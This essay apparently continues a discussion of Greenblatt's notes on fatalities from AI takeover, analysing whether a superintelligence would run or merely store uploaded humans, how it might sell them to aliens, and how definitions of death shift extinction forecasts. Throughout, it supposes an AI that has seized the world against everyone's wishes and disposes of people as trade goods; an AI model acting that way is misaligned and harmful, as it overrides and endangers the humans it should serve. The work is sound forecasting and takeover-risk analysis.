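A buyer might want an original that has never run. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter suggested that some aliens might prefer a "pristine stasis copy" of humanity to a stunted one that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. But the AI could run any number of copies and still sell the untouched record, since copying a file doesn't change it. The AI would have a reason to leave everyone off only if the buyer cared that no copy had ever run, much as a collector might pay extra for the only print of a photograph. The buyer would also have to trust the AI's claim that no copy had run, unless it had access to the AI's history or could predict its behaviour very well.

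The same discussion contains a better argument for storage. When the AI decides what to do with people, it doesn't yet know which aliens exist or what they would pay for. The commenter argued that uploads suit the widest variety of buyers, because the AI can always rebuild the old solar system from its records. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted on an original that had continued without a break.

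More kinds of buyer can also raise the price. Suppose an altruist would pay up to 100 units to rescue humanity. If nobody else is interested, the AI might have to settle for 5. If a curious zookeeper would pay 60, the altruist has to offer more than that. If the zookeeper outbids the altruist, the AI sells humanity to the zookeeper.

This is a good reason to make records but a weak reason not to run them. An AI that kept living people as well as their records could satisfy every buyer the commenter described. Greenblatt also replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that typical humans would consider about as bad as death. If he is right, the best offer might go to an AI that had treated people well all along. The commenter, however, thought aliens could care about so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match ours.

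A superintelligence might also leave the records unrun for security. Unlike a stored record, a running person can learn and communicate, and so might find a flaw in the simulation or be useful to a rival AI. A superintelligence that controlled everything the person saw would probably face very little danger, so this risk would matter only if it also had very little to gain from running them. Theft seems a more serious risk, but thieves can copy an archive whether or not it is running, so an AI that was worried enough about theft would delete the records.

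The AI might also think running people is wrong. One reader of Greenblatt's notes guessed that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. An AI that respected such wishes would want consent, but it can't ask a record. It would have to run the person to ask them, rely on what they said before the scan, or predict their answer.

A moral objection to running people doesn't by itself explain why the AI would keep their records. If it was certain that it should never run someone, it could delete that person's record. It would keep the record if it was unsure what was right and expected to understand the question better later, which is Arrow and Fisher's argument applied to ethics. An AI this careful about consent seems unlikely to have seized the world against everyone's wishes, though its goals could be an odd mixture.

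If a superintelligence never runs the emulations, the most likely reason seems to be that running them wouldn't benefit it, because this explanation requires no special buyer, threat or principle. But running them might benefit the AI a million years from now, even if it wouldn't today.

### When "never" is the right word

Let h be the yearly chance that a reason to run the archive arises, and d the yearly chance that the AI loses or deletes the archive. If both are small and stay the same:

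chance of ever running = h ÷ (h + d)

The formula works because the wait ends with whichever event comes first, and in any year the odds between them are h to d. The wait lasts 1 ÷ (h + d) years on average.

| Yearly chance of a reason to run (h) | Yearly chance of loss (d) | Chance of ever running | Average wait until either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% | 500,000 years |
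| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 million years |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a quadrillion | 99.9% | 1 trillion years |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 million years |

The chance that an archive is ever run depends only on the ratio of h to d. In the fourth row, nothing happens for about a trillion years, yet the people in the archive are almost certain to wake, and to them it would seem to happen straight after the scan. An archive will never be run if h is zero, and will almost certainly never be run if h is a thousand times smaller than d.

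It can also be nearly right for a perfectly safe archive, if h keeps shrinking. h might shrink as the AI learned everything it wanted to know about people and the expansion of the universe carried possible buyers out of reach. If h started at 1 in a billion a year and halved every million years, the chance that the archive would ever be run would be about 0.14%.

These are the chances that at least part of the archive is run, and any one person's chance could be much lower. If each reason to run it required only 3,000 people, chosen at random, one person's chance in the first row would fall from 50% to about 1 in 2.8 million.

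Anyone who hoped to be run would therefore want to give the AI a reason to choose them. Chalmers discusses this problem for people who might be reconstructed from records, and doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct everyone. One idea is to leave the successors money in an account that earns compound interest, but money might be worthless by then. His own strategy is to write about uploading, so that they might reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

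Spreading copies of the archive around the galaxy protects it from accidents, which lowers d. It raises the chance of a run in another way if different minds control the copies. If 1,000 keepers each had an independent 0.1% chance of running their copy, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. A single AI with one plan would make the same decision about every copy. But Chakrabarti points out that the speed of light limits an AI's control over its distant agents, whose goals might drift away from its own. After a billion years, one of those agents might want to run people even if the original AI never did.

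The AI's choices also connect the two rates. If it keeps the archive only for its option value, it will delete the records once the chance of using them is too low to justify the storage. An AI that keeps storing them presumably still thinks it might use them, but it could sell them or use them as a source of data without running anyone.

Impatience affects this less than it might seem to. In the model, the cost of storage and the chance of a use both recur every year, so if keeping the archive is worthwhile this year, it is worthwhile every year. Impatience mainly affects whether the AI makes the archive at all. If it would use the archive only once, a finished archive is worth:

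(h × net gain − yearly storage) ÷ (discount rate + h + d)

If h and d are both 1 in 1,000, the net gain is 10,000 units and storage takes 1 unit a year, the archive is worth 4,500 units to a perfectly patient AI. It is worth 750 units at a discount rate of 1% a year and 88 at 10%. If scanning everyone took 500 units, an AI with the 10% rate wouldn't scan them, but it would keep an archive it already had. This assumes a use could turn up in any year, not just in the distant future.

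### Whether a stored person has survived

Greenblatt's judgement that an upload counts as dead if it never wakes seems right on any theory of personal identity. Chalmers distinguishes the optimistic view, that an upload is the same person as the original, from the pessimistic view, that it is someone else. On the optimistic view, an upload rebuilt from records is like a patient waking from a long coma. But a record that never runs has no experiences and never wakes, so even on that view the person's life ended with the scan.

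Philosophers disagree about whether running a person's record would bring back that person or create someone else. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 professional philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies. The survey didn't cover uploading, which also replaces the brain with a computer.

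An optimist therefore can't say on the day of the scan whether someone has survived it, because that depends on what the AI does with the record, perhaps a billion years later.

Nate Soares replied to Greenblatt that the traditional concept of death becomes unclear in cases like these. He asked what we should say if an AI sells several copies of the same person, if someone first runs in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or if the aliens distort a person's mind before restoring it. Soares regards this as a tangent, and he expects most versions of the story to include a step that most people would call death.

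His questions have at least partial answers. Chalmers discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that someone who splits in two can survive as both successors without being identical to either. By the same reasoning, a person whose copies went to several buyers could survive as all of them. Greenblatt's definition of death addresses distorted minds, since it includes changing someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. The long delay matters least, since the stored person doesn't experience it.

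### What forecasts count as extinction

The definition of death can greatly change a forecast. Greenblatt originally estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about 50% of people on average. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leaves every human dead within 300 years, and he doesn't count people who accept being uploaded as dead.

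Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 50% chance of leaving some people physically alive, a 10% chance of leaving only running uploads, a 5% chance of leaving only an archive that first runs after more than 300 years, a 20% chance of leaving only an archive that never runs, and a 15% chance of leaving nothing. Suppose also that all the uploads would be content with their situation.

| Definition of extinction | Chance |
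|---|---|
| No human is physically alive | 50% |
| Nobody is physically alive or has run within 300 years | 40% |
| Nobody is physically alive or will ever run | 35% |
| No people and no brain records are left | 15% |

Two forecasters could agree on every one of these outcomes and still report chances of extinction as far apart as 15% and 50%.

This problem is worse when a forecast has a deadline. If h and d are both 1 in a million, the archive has about a 0.03% chance of running within 300 years but a 50% chance of running eventually. Someone judging Greenblatt's forecast after 300 years couldn't tell whether the people in that archive were dead by his definition, because that would depend on whether anyone ever ran them.

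Greenblatt says that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much, because he expects much of the effort to preserve people to come from a wish to respect what they want. This definition matters far more to forecasters who expect an AI to keep only records. Even so, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of extinction from industrial expansion alone from 15% to about 25%, and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction was driving much of the change in his views. Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by giving separate chances for living people, running uploads and stored records.
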